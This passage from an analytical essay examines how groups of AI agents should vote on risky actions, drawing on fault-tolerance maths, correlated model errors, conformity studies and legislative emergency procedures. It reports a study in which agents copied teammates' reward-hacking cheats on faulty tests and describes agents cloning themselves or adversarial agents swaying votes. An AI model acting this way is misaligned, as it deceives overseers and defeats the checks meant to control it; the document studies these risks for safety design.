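- Any two quorums must share at least one sound member. Two groups of *q* members drawn from *n* overlap in at least 2*q* − *n* members. Since *f* of those might be faulty, 2*q* − *n* must be at least *f* + 1.

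Putting the largest possible quorum, *n* − *f*, into the second condition gives 2(*n* − *f*) − *n* ≥ *f* + 1, which simplifies to *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1. The smallest group that can tolerate *f* faulty members therefore has 3*f* + 1 members and a quorum of 2*f* + 1. Any two quorums then share at least:

2(2*f* + 1) − (3*f* + 1) = *f* + 1 members

A group needs ten members and a quorum of seven to tolerate three faulty members. Any two groups of seven share at least four members, and at most three of those are faulty, so at least one is sound. That member votes for only one of two conflicting proposals, so the group cannot approve both.

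A threshold of six votes out of ten would not be enough. Two groups of six might share only two members. If those two were faulty, they could vote with four sound members to destroy a batch and with the other four to ship it, giving both orders six votes.

By the same calculation, sixty agents could tolerate up to nineteen faulty members if every decision needed 40 votes. The antibiotic vote had no such requirement, so while the nine were ordering the stock destroyed, nine other agents could have voted to send it to the clinics, and the warehouse would have had two valid orders.

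This guarantee rules out only conflicting decisions, and only while the number of faulty members is within the limit. A "sound" member is one that follows the voting procedure, but it can still be wrong about contamination, so forty agents could follow every step and destroy good medicine. The calculation also leaves out the twelve clinics, since they are not among the *n*. The limit of nineteen is hard to trust if many of the sixty run on the same model, because correlated errors (mistakes that agents tend to make together) could affect more than nineteen at once.

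### Votes that someone can copy or borrow

All these rules assume a fixed list of members. A legislature has one because nobody can produce another hundred representatives overnight, but anyone with enough computing power can produce another hundred agents. If the reserve admitted every agent that applied, the seven that voted for destruction could start 47 copies of themselves. There would then be 107 members, 54 of them in favour, which is enough to satisfy even the strictest rule in the table, a majority of the whole membership.

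Giving each hospital one vote, however many agents it runs, removes the benefit of copying agents. Some systems instead tie votes to something scarce, such as money. That also makes copying pointless, but a participant can borrow money to get more votes.

Beanstalk, a cryptocurrency project, lost about $182 million in this way on April 17, 2022. People who deposited funds with Beanstalk received votes on changes to its software. An emergency rule allowed a proposal to take effect after only one day if it had two-thirds of all votes. An attacker submitted a proposal that would hand over the project's funds and waited for the day to pass. Then, in a single transaction, the attacker borrowed about $1 billion in cryptocurrency, deposited it to gain more than two-thirds of the votes, passed the proposal, took the funds and repaid the loan.

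A higher quorum would have made little difference, because the attacker supplied the participation as well as the approval. Beanstalk's threshold of two-thirds of all votes was already stricter than a majority of all members. The attack worked because Beanstalk counted votes that the attacker had held for only a moment, and because the one-day wait came before the vote. Other members couldn't see who had the majority until the money was gone. Counting only votes held before the proposal appeared would have stopped the attack, and a delay between the vote and its effect would have given people a chance to respond.

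One agent can cast many votes without paying for them. If a busy agent lets another vote for it, or a coordinator votes for the helpers it has started, thirty votes may reflect one judgement. On the OpenAI agents' message board, anyone could post under any name, so a reader could not have known how many agents supported a plan.

Schrock (2026), in *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)*, proposes counting people instead of agents. Under this draft specification, a dangerous action goes ahead only if a set number of named people approve it, each signing that exact action with a separate key. Neither a hijacked agent nor someone who had stolen one person's key could authorize the action alone. Schrock acknowledges that the scheme cannot stop approvers from conspiring, or one person from registering under several identities. Extra signatures may also make each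 signer feel less responsible, so the draft reserves the procedure for rare actions with serious consequences.

The draft's default settings would be awkward for the reserve at night, because all signatures must fall within fifteen minutes of the first. If one pharmacist answered after five minutes and another after the usual 25, the first signature would have expired. An organisation can choose a longer period, but that also gives an attacker who already has one signature more time to obtain another.

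### Matching the quorum to the stakes

Legislatures require more agreement for some decisions than for others. According to Rybicki, the House passes most bills by a simple majority of those voting but needs two-thirds to expel a member or override a president's veto. Ko and Jin similarly suggest that agents adjust the required number to a decision's stakes and reversibility. For example, a 3–2 majority might be enough for a low-stakes decision but not for a high-stakes one.

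Ko and Jin also ask what should happen if three agents agree with low confidence and two disagree with high confidence. One option they mention is to weight votes by confidence, but that would reward agents for overstating how sure they are. Their story illustrates the risk. A compromised smart speaker joins the objects around the boy and keeps reporting that he sounds fine. When the group averages these reports with the cafeteria tray's 85% concern, the result falls below its threshold for acting. Ko and Jin propose all of this as research questions and have not tested any of it.

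A scale for the antibiotic reserve might let any two agents impose a four-hour quarantine but require 40 votes and a person's approval to destroy stock. The hospitals and clinics would have to set each command's level in advance. If the agents classified commands themselves, they could call the destruction of stock a routine disposal and use the lower requirement.

Nine agents responding at 2 a.m. cannot meet a requirement of 40 votes, so nobody destroys the stock that night. This is acceptable because the quarantine keeps patients safe in the meantime. The same requirement would be a bad rule if the reserve's refrigeration failed and the drugs would spoil within ten minutes unless somebody moved them. Waiting would then be as irreversible as destroying them, so the quorum would have to depend on what would be lost by doing nothing.

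## When do many votes amount to only one or two?

A large majority is good evidence only if the voters reached their views separately. With sixty agents, forty votes for destroying the antibiotics would meet the quorum required in fault-tolerant computing. But if all forty agents ran on one model and misread the warning in the same way, the reserve would have counted a single mistake forty times.

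### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the classic argument for trusting majorities, known as Condorcet's jury theorem, in 1785. Suppose a group must choose between two answers, one of which is correct, and each voter picks the correct one with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. If *p* is above one half, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows. If *p* is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right.

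Suppose three agents each judge contamination warnings correctly 80% of the time. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

A majority vote of three agents is therefore right about 90% of the time, and a majority vote of nine would be right 98% of the time. If each agent were right only 40% of the time, a majority vote of three would be right 35% of the time.

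Voters are independent here if, once we know the correct answer, learning that one voter got it wrong tells us nothing about whether another did. Accurate voters agree often even when they are independent.

Voters who rely on the same evidence don't meet this condition. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that the theorem needs the facts themselves to be the last thing that influences all the votes. In courtrooms and many expert panels, that last influence is a shared body of evidence. The nine agents all read the same warning about the antibiotics. If a laboratory had mixed up two samples, every careful reader would have reached the same wrong conclusion, and more readers would not have helped.

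Looking only at votes on one particular warning fixes the shared evidence and so restores independence, but that warning might be misleading, in which case each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann describe this as a fundamental tension between independence and competence. They conclude that the infallibility of huge groups follows only from unjustified premises. The more modest claim that larger groups are more reliable still holds, and Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) prove a version of the theorem in which large groups are fallible but better than small ones.

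### The effective number of votes

A formula from survey statistics estimates how much a group loses when its votes are correlated. The average of *n* independent votes, each with variance *v*, has a variance of *v*/*n*. If the average correlation between pairs of votes is *r*, the variance rises to *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The effective number of votes is the number of independent votes whose average would vary just as much:

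effective votes = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Researchers usually calculate the correlation *r* from errors, scoring each vote 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The *n* votes count as *n* votes when *r* is 0 and as only one when *r* is 1.

| Average correlation | 9 votes | 60 votes | 1,000 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 60 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

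The effective number of votes cannot exceed 1/*r*, however large the group. If the correlation *r* is 0.6, going from nine agents to a thousand adds about a tenth of an effective vote. Baronchelli makes the same point about markets, where millions of participants can behave like a handful if they think alike.

Suppose the seven votes to destroy the antibiotics came from the seven agents on the same model, and that those seven always err together, while the other two err independently of them and of each other. Then 21 of the 36 pairs of agents have a correlation of 1, and the other 15 have a correlation of 0. The average correlation is 0.58, so the nine votes are worth about 1.6 independent votes.

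Even that overstates the majority's accuracy. The seven always outvote the other two, so the majority is right exactly as often as a single agent. The formula measures the variance of an average, which is only a guide to how often a majority is right.

The error can also be much larger. Consider two groups of three agents, where each agent is wrong half the time and every pair's errors have zero correlation. In the first group, exactly two agents err in 75% of cases, each pair equally often, and none err in the rest, so the majority is wrong 75% of the time. In the second, exactly one agent errs in 75% of cases, each agent equally often, and all three err in the rest, so the majority is wrong only 25% of the time. The formula gives both groups three effective votes.

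Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often all the members of a group fail at once. When Chen tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, all of them failed on the same 17, or about 5%. This was more than twice the rate that standard statistical models predicted from the pairwise correlations.

### How often different models err together

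Copies of one model are likely to share mistakes, but different models share many too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to over 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

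Shared errors of this kind can make a panel worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the models was right, but the others often outvoted it.

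In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the effective number of votes directly. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right 72% of the time, barely better than its best member, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right about 94% of the time.

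Some of these questions may have no clear answer, which would exaggerate the models' errors, but the nine votes still amounted to only 2.7 effective votes on questions where at least 80% of the people agreed. Kohli estimates that ten people answering the same kinds of question would provide four to six effective votes. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made their errors more alike. The models are no longer current, and judging sentences is a narrow task, so the figure of 2.2 may not apply to other decisions.

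Using models from different developers is an obvious remedy, but it may not help much. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why lower correlation can bring little benefit. If two reviewers wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the rate at which both accept the same false claim is:

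*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose two reviewers each accept 20% of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Both will accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this shared error rate only to 8.2%, while halving each reviewer's own error rate lowers it to 4.2% at the original correlation. Gorbett and colleagues read models' judgements from their internal activity and found that pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The shared error rate fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another method of reading the activity. For the antibiotic reserve, replacing some agents with less accurate ones just to have more brands could therefore do harm.

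### Semantic Quorum Assurance

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a panel whose members have different jobs as well as different models, to try to make their judgements more varied. The panel checks changes that AI agents propose to cloud computing systems. An agent may have permission for a change and write the command correctly, but still cause a disaster. In one example, an agent told to free up disk space misunderstands the name of a backup folder called "active" and orders the deletion of the only copies from which the company could restore its database.

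The system handles a proposed change in six steps:

1. The agent writes down the exact change and the conditions that must still hold afterwards, and attaches the evidence it used. It has no power to make the change itself.
2. Software gives the change a risk score from 0 to 1. The score depends on the worst feature of the change, so an irreversible deletion scores high even if the data is not sensitive. Old or missing evidence raises the score further.
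3. Software selects a panel of other agents, called validators, which can read the relevant information but cannot change anything. In the tests, low-risk changes had two validators, medium-risk changes four and high-risk changes seven. The panel must mix models and roles, such as security auditor and backup reviewer, and it cannot include two validators whose past errors are too closely correlated. If no suitable panel exists, the system rejects the change or escalates it.
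4. Each validator works in its own sealed environment, votes to approve or reject, and signs its vote. Software sets the confidence attached to the vote, using the validator's past reliability instead of accepting its own claim to be sure.
5. Software adds up the approvals, weighted by expertise and confidence. The total required rises with the risk. If a validator in a critical role rejects the change with high confidence, that is a veto, however many others approve.
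6. A separate gate confirms that the selected validators voted on this exact change, and only then carries it out.

He and Yu wrote 500 scenarios, used 100 to set up the system, and tested it on the other 400. Their main results cover 120 unsafe and 250 safe changes, each tried five times.

| Method | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| One agent checking its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
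| Panel using one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Semantic Quorum Assurance | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The 0.3% is about two approvals in 600 trials. The median delay ranged from 1.45 seconds for low-risk changes to 4.12 seconds for high-risk ones.

The panel using one model approved about as many unsafe changes as the single agent, so the extra votes gave no visible protection. But every member of that panel ran on a small, fast model, while the full system also used stronger ones. Better models may therefore explain part of the drop in unsafe approvals from 21.0% to 0.3%. The roles and vetoes also seem to have mattered, since unsafe approvals rose to 14.8% when all validators had generic roles and to 3.7% without vetoes. Different roles may lead agents to look for different problems in a way that different brands of model alone do not.

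He and Yu generated the scenarios from templates and labelled them by their own rules, so the results may not hold for real systems. The main figures also leave out ambiguous scenarios, in which a careful validator should reject or escalate the change because information is missing. A single unconfirmed contamination warning would belong in that group. When they simulated perfectly correlated errors, the full system approved 8.4% of unsafe changes. They do not claim to guarantee safety, and their validators judge only whether a change is safe, not whether the agent's principal has any right to make it.

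### Influence before the vote

He and Yu's validators cannot see one another's votes, but agents in many other groups can, and they may converge before the votes are counted.

De Marzo and colleagues, whose groups of up to a thousand agents agreed on a meaningless option, found a simple rule behind the convergence. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, the probability that an agent chooses option A is approximately:

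½(1 + tanh(*βm*))

Here *m* is the share of agents favouring A minus the share favouring B. *β*, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the majority. The function tanh turns any number into a value between −1 and 1.

Suppose 60 agents in a group of 100 favour A, so *m* is 0.2. If *β* is 0, the next agent to choose ignores the others and picks A half the time. If *β* is 1, it picks A about 60% of the time, which roughly preserves the existing split. If *β* is 3.75, it picks A 82% of the time, and each agent that switches to A makes the next more likely to follow, so a small lead that arose by chance can grow until the group is unanimous.

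The agents had no reason to prefer either option, so even a vote of 1,000 to 0 would not have been evidence that one was better. Öz notes that the experiment did not test whether agents can resist a majority that is wrong. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) extends this approach to cases where one position is worse. Across nine models, an agent's choice depended on both its own leaning and the group's influence. Agents that behaved well individually could get stuck in a bad position as a group. A few adversarial agents could also push a population past a tipping point, and the population did not return to its earlier position when they stopped.

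The share of agents needed to change a group's choice varies widely. In the naming game of Ashery and colleagues, agents that always used a rival name had to make up between 2% and 67% of the population before everyone switched, depending on the model and the name. Two percent is about one agent in 48, and 67% is a majority. Populations of one model abandoned the weaker name even without such agents. Similar experiments with people found a tipping point of about 25%, but designers cannot assume that a particular percentage is safe for AI agents.

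The same experiments show how a group can acquire a preference that its members lack. New agents running on Llama 3.1 70B chose the names Q and M about equally often. An agent that failed to match its partner usually switched to the name its partner had chosen. After two failures, though, its choice depended on the order in which it had played the names. Agents that had played M and then Q chose M next 85% of the time, but agents that had played Q and then M chose Q only 45% of the time. Over many encounters, this imbalance led the population to favour M.

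Some critics argued that the models might only be reproducing patterns from their training data, and the researchers responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). Who is right matters little for judging a vote, because agents that all repeat a pattern from their training have not made separate judgements either.

Cheating can spread among agents in a similar way to names. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems, each with one faulty test. An honest agent could either submit correct code and fail that test, or report the fault. An agent could pass the test only by cheating, which its instructions forbade.

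Of the agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, marked as accepted or rejected. When the record contained only honest work, 4% cheated, but when it contained a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too. Because they wrote original code to cheat, a reviewer might have mistaken their submissions for separate solutions.

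Many agents seem to have treated acceptance as permission. Adding one line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. But even a rejected cheat showed agents a method that worked. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and a third of the agents that saw them still cheated.

Objections worked better when they came early. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest agent reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. When the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning. This suggests that it is better to hear objections before announcing that a proposal has passed.

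Models differed sharply in Vaid's experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks, so the results don't show how often cheating would start to spread in ordinary work.

Discussion can spread honest mistakes too. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) had three models read the same sources and decide the outcomes of 1,189 real-world questions on topics such as elections and sports. When the models answered separately and the system weighted their votes by confidence, the group was right 83.4% of the time, one percentage point better than its best member. When they debated first, accuracy fell to about 76%, below that of every model alone. Kota attributes the drop to confident models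 persuading others to abandon correct answers.

### What near-unanimity is worth

A large share of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, but this was weak evidence that the attack was justified, because many of them were following others. A simple calculation shows how much copying can weaken such evidence, even when everyone is trying to be accurate.

Suppose one contamination warning in a hundred is real, and an agent judges both real and false warnings correctly 80% of the time. Each independent vote that the stock is contaminated multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and each vote against divides them by 4. A 7 to 2 vote for contamination by nine independent agents would multiply the odds by 4⁵, or 1,024, and raise the probability of contamination from 1% to 91%.

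If the seven are copies that always agree, they count as one judgement, while the two objectors, if independent, count as two. That makes two judgements to one against contamination, and the probability of contamination falls to about 0.3%. The same 7–2 vote can be strong evidence for either side, depending on how the agents reached it.

Agreement does carry some information. Kohli's panel was right on 91% of the questions where all nine models agreed and on 63% of the others. But independent judges would almost never all be wrong together, and this panel was wrong on 9% of its unanimous verdicts. In Kota's study, unanimous answers with high confidence were right 97.9% of the time and covered nearly half the questions. A unanimous panel's record on similar questions is therefore the best evidence of how far to trust it, since that record already includes the effect of shared errors.

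The antibiotic reserve could ask its agents for sealed votes and count all copies of one model as a single opinion on whether the stock is contaminated. It should not combine votes this way when the hospitals decide whether to give up their property. Forty hospitals that use the same model are still forty owners, each with its own patients to consider, and if they have authorised their agents' votes, those votes express the consent of forty separate hospitals.

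## How do institutions decide when members cannot be reached?

If the antibiotic reserve required 40 votes and only nine agents answered, it could not act until more agents answered. Legislatures face the same problem when an attack, a war or an epidemic keeps members away, and several have written procedures for it. The procedures differ most in how they treat members who don't respond. The US House of Representatives stops counting them when it calculates its quorum, and Germany's parliament hands its powers to a committee. The United Nations General Assembly treated silence as approval during the COVID-19 pandemic. In Italy, an emergency measure lapses if parliament doesn't act on it.

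### The US House recounts its members

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US House of Representatives had to consider how it would work if hundreds of its members were dead or injured. According to Tom Wickham (2024), a former parliamentarian of the House (its adviser on procedure), it had few options beyond hoping that nobody present would point out the lack of a quorum. A bipartisan task force studied the problem but made no recommendation about the quorum.

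Deaths alone would not stop the House from meeting, because it defines a quorum as a majority of the members who are "chosen, sworn, and living". In an example from Brookings' *Preface* on the continuity of government, only five members survive, and three of them might elect a new Speaker. Members who are alive but in hospital, stranded or missing cause more difficulty because they still count toward the total. Suppose an attack killed 200 of the 435 members and only 85 of the 235 survivors could attend. The quorum would be 118, so the House could not pass anything.

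In January 2005 the House adopted a procedure for this situation. U.S. House of Representatives' *Rule XX* sets out four steps, which must follow one another without an adjournment:

1. The members present vote on whether to compel the others to attend. The procedure can continue whichever way they vote.
2. The House calls for its members for more than 72 hours, not counting recesses, and still has no quorum.
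3. The Sergeant-at-Arms, the House's chief security officer, reports to the Speaker and the leaders of both parties that a catastrophe is the cause. The report names the members who are incapacitated, unable to attend or unaccounted for, and lists the vacant seats. The Speaker announces its contents, and nobody can appeal.
4. The House calls for its members for more than 24 hours again, still without a quorum.

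The members who answer the last call make up the "provisional number" of the House, and a majority of them is a quorum. In the example, the provisional number would be 85 and the quorum 43, so 22 members, holding 5% of the seats, could pass a bill.

No single official controls the process. The Sergeant-at-Arms must consult the House's doctor and clerk, as well as health and police officials, and must update the report every day the House meets. The Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Floor Procedures in the 109th Congress* (2005) adds that a majority of those present can stop the process by adjourning. Members who arrive late increase the provisional number, and the arrangement ends as soon as enough members appear to form an ordinary quorum.

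The rule places one explicit limit on the smaller House, which may not vacate the seat of a member who is unhurt but cannot reach the chamber. The smaller House can otherwise pass laws on any subject, and the rule sets no expiry date for those laws.

They might also be in charge for months. A separate law requires special elections within 49 days if more than 100 seats are vacant. But the Congressional Research Service's *Continuity of Congressional Representation* (2024) found that only four of the 110 special elections since September 2002 met that deadline.

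If the reserve copied only the last step of the House's procedure, the nine agents that answered would become the provisional number, five would be a quorum, and three could order the stock destroyed. The House avoids this by first spending more than four days looking for its missing members. Wickham calls the timeline extremely slow and suggests that the House could review the waiting periods, since communications have improved.

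### Whether the recount is constitutional

Under the US Constitution, a majority of each chamber is a quorum, but the text does not specify a majority of what. Critics of the House's practice think it means a majority of the seats, which would always be 218. Senator John Cornyn (2003) argued that leaving power to a few members was constitutionally dubious and threatened democratic legitimacy, since members from one region might legislate for the whole country. He admitted that if a quorum required a majority of all seats, terrorists could shut Congress down by killing or injuring enough members.

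Supporters can cite *Ballin*, in which the Supreme Court let the House choose any reasonable method of counting. The U.S. Government Publishing Office's *House Practice* treats a quorum as a fraction, with the members present as the numerator and the members who exist as the denominator. *Ballin* concerned only the numerator. The current way of counting the denominator comes from a Speaker's ruling in 1906. *The Quorum Call Is Coming from Inside the House* (2025), a law review note, doubts that this method would survive in a court that defers to the intentions of the Constitution's drafters.

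The House parliamentarian had no clear answer in 2004 and advised that the House could make an initial judgement by voting. It voted 224 to 192 to consider the new rules and 220 to 195 to adopt them. *What's in a House quorum?* (Marquette, 2020) reports that no Democrat voted in favour and that the political scientist Norman Ornstein objected that the rule could produce a quorum of two. By 2020, the House had never used the procedure and nobody had challenged it in court.

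During the pandemic, the US House let absent members vote by proxy through colleagues and counted them towards the quorum. Texas sued over a 2022 spending law passed this way. The state won in the trial court but lost 2 to 1 on appeal, where Judge James Graves wrote that the Constitution "contains no physical-presence requirement" (The Washington Times, 2026). In January 2026 the full Fifth Circuit appeals court set that decision aside and agreed to rehear the case (*Texas v. Bondi*, 2026). In November it ruled 9 to 8 that proxy votes do not count towards a quorum (Political Wire, *Biden-Era Spending Law Found Unconstitutional*, 2026).

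That ruling does not settle whether the provisional quorum is constitutional. The pandemic rule counted absent members towards the quorum, while the 2005 rule calculates the quorum only from the members who attend. But a court that reads the quorum requirement strictly may not allow either. The case is also awkward for the reserve, because every agent that votes for a hospital is a kind of proxy. If the reserve wanted a quorum to show that the hospitals themselves had taken part, counting agents would not be enough.

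### Germany appoints a substitute in advance

In 1968, Germany added its emergency procedure to the Basic Law, its constitution, with an earlier failure in mind. Under the Weimar constitution, the president could issue emergency decrees and parliament could cancel them, but the president could also dissolve parliament. In July 1930, parliament cancelled a set of decrees. President Hindenburg dissolved it the same day and soon issued similar decrees.

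The Basic Law instead provides for a Joint Committee of 48 people. The Bundestag, the elected chamber, supplies 32 in proportion to the strength of its parties, and none of these may be government ministers. The Bundesrat, which represents the states, supplies the other 16, one from each state. State representatives normally vote as their governments instruct, but on this committee they may decide for themselves. The government must keep the committee informed of its plans for a war, so members should have some idea of what to expect.

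The committee can take over only in a "state of defence", when an armed attack on Germany has begun or is imminent. The Bundestag declares this at the government's request, by two-thirds of the votes cast, including a majority of its members, and with the Bundesrat's consent. The committee must then find, by two-thirds of the votes cast and with at least 25 votes in favour, that the Bundestag cannot meet in time or cannot form a quorum. A vote of 24 to 0 would therefore fail. Under the House's rule, the required number can fall when members fail to answer, but the committee's minimum stays at 25.

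From then on, the committee exercises the powers of both chambers, with several exceptions:

- It may not amend or suspend the Basic Law.
- It may not transfer powers to international bodies or redraw the borders of the states.
- It may not impair the work of the Federal Constitutional Court.

Nobody may dissolve the Bundestag during a state of defence, which closes the Weimar loophole. The committee's laws expire no later than six months after the state of defence ends. With the Bundesrat's consent, the Bundestag can repeal them sooner and can end the state of defence.

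One weakness of the procedure is that the committee can itself declare a state of defence if the Bundestag cannot meet to do so. The same 25 people could therefore declare the emergency, decide that parliament was unable to act and take over its powers. Germany has never activated the committee, so nobody knows how well the limits would work.

The reserve could easily adapt this arrangement. The hospitals and clinics could choose in advance which nine agents decide for everyone, rather than leaving the decision to the nine that answer fastest. They could set aside seats for the clinics and limit how many of the nine run on any one AI model.

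### The United Nations treats silence as approval

When the pandemic made it unsafe for diplomats to gather in the UN General Assembly's hall in New York, the Assembly authorised its president on March 27, 2020 to send proposals to all 193 member states under a "silence procedure". The president first had to judge that a meeting was impracticable and consult the General Committee, which includes the Assembly's vice-presidents. A proposal passed if no state objected by a deadline, which had to be at least 72 hours away. The Assembly would take note of the decision at its next meeting, without voting on it. The authority was temporary, and the Assembly extended it as the pandemic continued.

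Within days, the Assembly used this method to adopt a resolution calling for global solidarity against the virus. At about the same time, Russia proposed a rival text that also criticised economic sanctions imposed without the Security Council's approval. Ukraine, the United States, Britain and members of the European Union objected, and the text failed.

The UN General Assembly normally decides by a simple majority, or by two-thirds on important questions. Under the silence procedure, one objection was enough to block a text, so every state had a veto that the UN Charter does not give it in the Assembly. In June 2020, Britain, the United States, India and three other countries held up a declaration for the UN's 75th anniversary. They objected to the phrase "shared vision of a common future", which resembled a slogan of the Chinese Communist Party, and diplomats had to rewrite the sentence.

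Silence is also ambiguous. A large embassy can have a text reviewed in its capital within 72 hours, but a mission with three or four diplomats may stay silent only because it had no time to review it. Since nobody votes, outsiders cannot tell which governments supported a text and which only let it pass. The method also does not work for elections, where members must choose between candidates, so when the Assembly elected members of the Security Council that June, delegates came to the hall at staggered times to cast their ballots.

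With sixty agents, such a veto could block most proposals. If each agent had a 2% chance of objecting by mistake, independently of the others, at least one would block a harmless proposal about 70% of the time. The reserve could reduce this problem by sending a proposal to an ordinary vote when an agent objects, instead of rejecting it outright.

A very short window, like the 40 seconds one of the OpenAI agents allowed, has the opposite problem, because a proposal can pass before anyone has read it. The UN's 72 hours were at least long enough for most governments to read a text and ask for instructions. A comparable window for the reserve would have to give a pharmacist time to respond.

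### In Italy, silence cancels the measure

Italy's constitution allows the government to issue a decree with the force of law, without parliament's involvement, in "extraordinary cases of necessity and urgency". But the government must send the decree to parliament the same day, and the chambers must meet within five days, even if the president has dissolved them for an election. The decree loses its effect unless parliament converts it into an ordinary law within 60 days.

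When a decree loses its force, it is treated as if it had never been law. Parliament can pass a further law to deal with people who relied on it in the meantime. A 1988 law also bars decrees on certain subjects, including constitutional and electoral law, budgets and the ratification of treaties.

Under the UN's procedure, opponents of a proposal had to act in time to stop it, but in Italy supporters must act in time to keep a measure in force. A measure can therefore end because parliament is too busy or divided to agree on it. Italy's rule protects absent members better, provided that the government cannot reset the deadline.

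When emergency decrees were about to lapse, Italian governments used to issue new ones with much the same content, and some provisions stayed in force for years without parliament's approval. In 1996 the Constitutional Court banned this practice unless there were new grounds of necessity and urgency. In 2007 it struck down a provision that had plainly not been urgent, even though parliament had converted the decree into law. Governments still issue decrees often, sometimes dozens in a year, and frequently use confidence votes to get parliament to convert them.

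A conversion rule would suit a quarantine imposed by two agents, which would lapse unless the pharmacist confirmed it within four hours. It would not suit a decision to destroy the stock, because letting that decision lapse would not restore drugs that had already been destroyed.

### Who may declare an emergency

In *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), the political scientist Clinton Rossiter argued that the people who will hold emergency powers should never be the ones who decide to create them. His model was the Roman Republic, where one of the two consuls named a dictator, usually on the Senate's advice, who customarily served for no more than six months. The consul could not name himself, so he had less reason to exaggerate the danger.

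None of the four modern procedures follows this principle completely. At the UN, the Assembly's president judged that a meeting was impracticable, but the member states controlled the outcome. In the US House, an officer certifies the catastrophe to leaders from opposing parties, but all of them belong to the institution trying to resume work. In the worst case, Germany's committee can declare the emergency that gives it power. The Italian government declares the urgency and writes the decree, so almost all the protection comes afterwards.

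The nine agents also judged that there was an emergency and then used the power it seemed to justify. The reserve could have one group of agents assess the alarm and another choose the response. But this division would achieve little if both groups ran on the same model, so a person or a laboratory would provide a more independent check.

### Making each renewal harder

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman focused more on how emergencies end. After a terrorist attack, a legislature may reasonably grant broad powers within days, then keep renewing them because no politician wants the blame for the next attack. Under Ackerman's proposed "supermajoritarian escalator", the executive could act alone for a week or two. Continuing for two months would require a majority vote in the legislature. The next two-month extension would require 60%, the one after that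 70%, and every later one 80%.

A minority of just over a fifth could thus eventually end the emergency. South Africa has a milder version, in which a state of emergency lasts 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. The first extension requires a majority of the Assembly's members, and later ones require 60%.

Critics replied that a small minority might end powers the country still needed. The escalator may also fail to restrain a frightened legislature. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, and the National Assembly extended it that month by 551 votes to 6. The third extension, in May 2016, passed by 46 to 20 in a chamber of 577 deputies, just short of the 70% Ackerman would have required. After an attack in Nice that July, deputies approved a fourth extension by 489 to 26, which a threshold of 80% would not have blocked. The margins followed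 the public's fear more than the length of the emergency.

The reserve could require 31 of the sixty votes to extend a quarantine beyond its first four hours, then 36, 42 and 48 for further extensions. But if forty agents ran on the same model and made the same mistakes, they would need only eight others to reach even the highest threshold. Rising thresholds work only if the voters can come to doubt the emergency independently. Requiring a more senior person to approve each extension may work better than requiring more agents.

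### Questions before a fast decision

The House of Lords Constitution Committee, which examines the constitutional effects of British laws, took a more modest approach in its 2009 report *Fast-track Legislation*. It wanted ministers who rush a bill through Parliament to answer these questions publicly:

- Why is the fast track necessary?
- Why does each part of the bill need it?
- What has the government done to maximise the time for scrutiny?
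- How far have interested parties been able to influence the proposal?
- Does the bill have an expiry date, and if not, why not?
- How will Parliament review the law afterwards?
- Is existing law already sufficient?
- Have the relevant committees had an opportunity to examine the bill?

A government with a majority can still fast-track a law despite the questions. The committee has since complained repeatedly about fast-tracked laws for Northern Ireland. An expiry date can also become a formality. Britain passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act within days of the Birmingham pub bombings in 1974, and Parliament kept renewing or replacing it until 2000.

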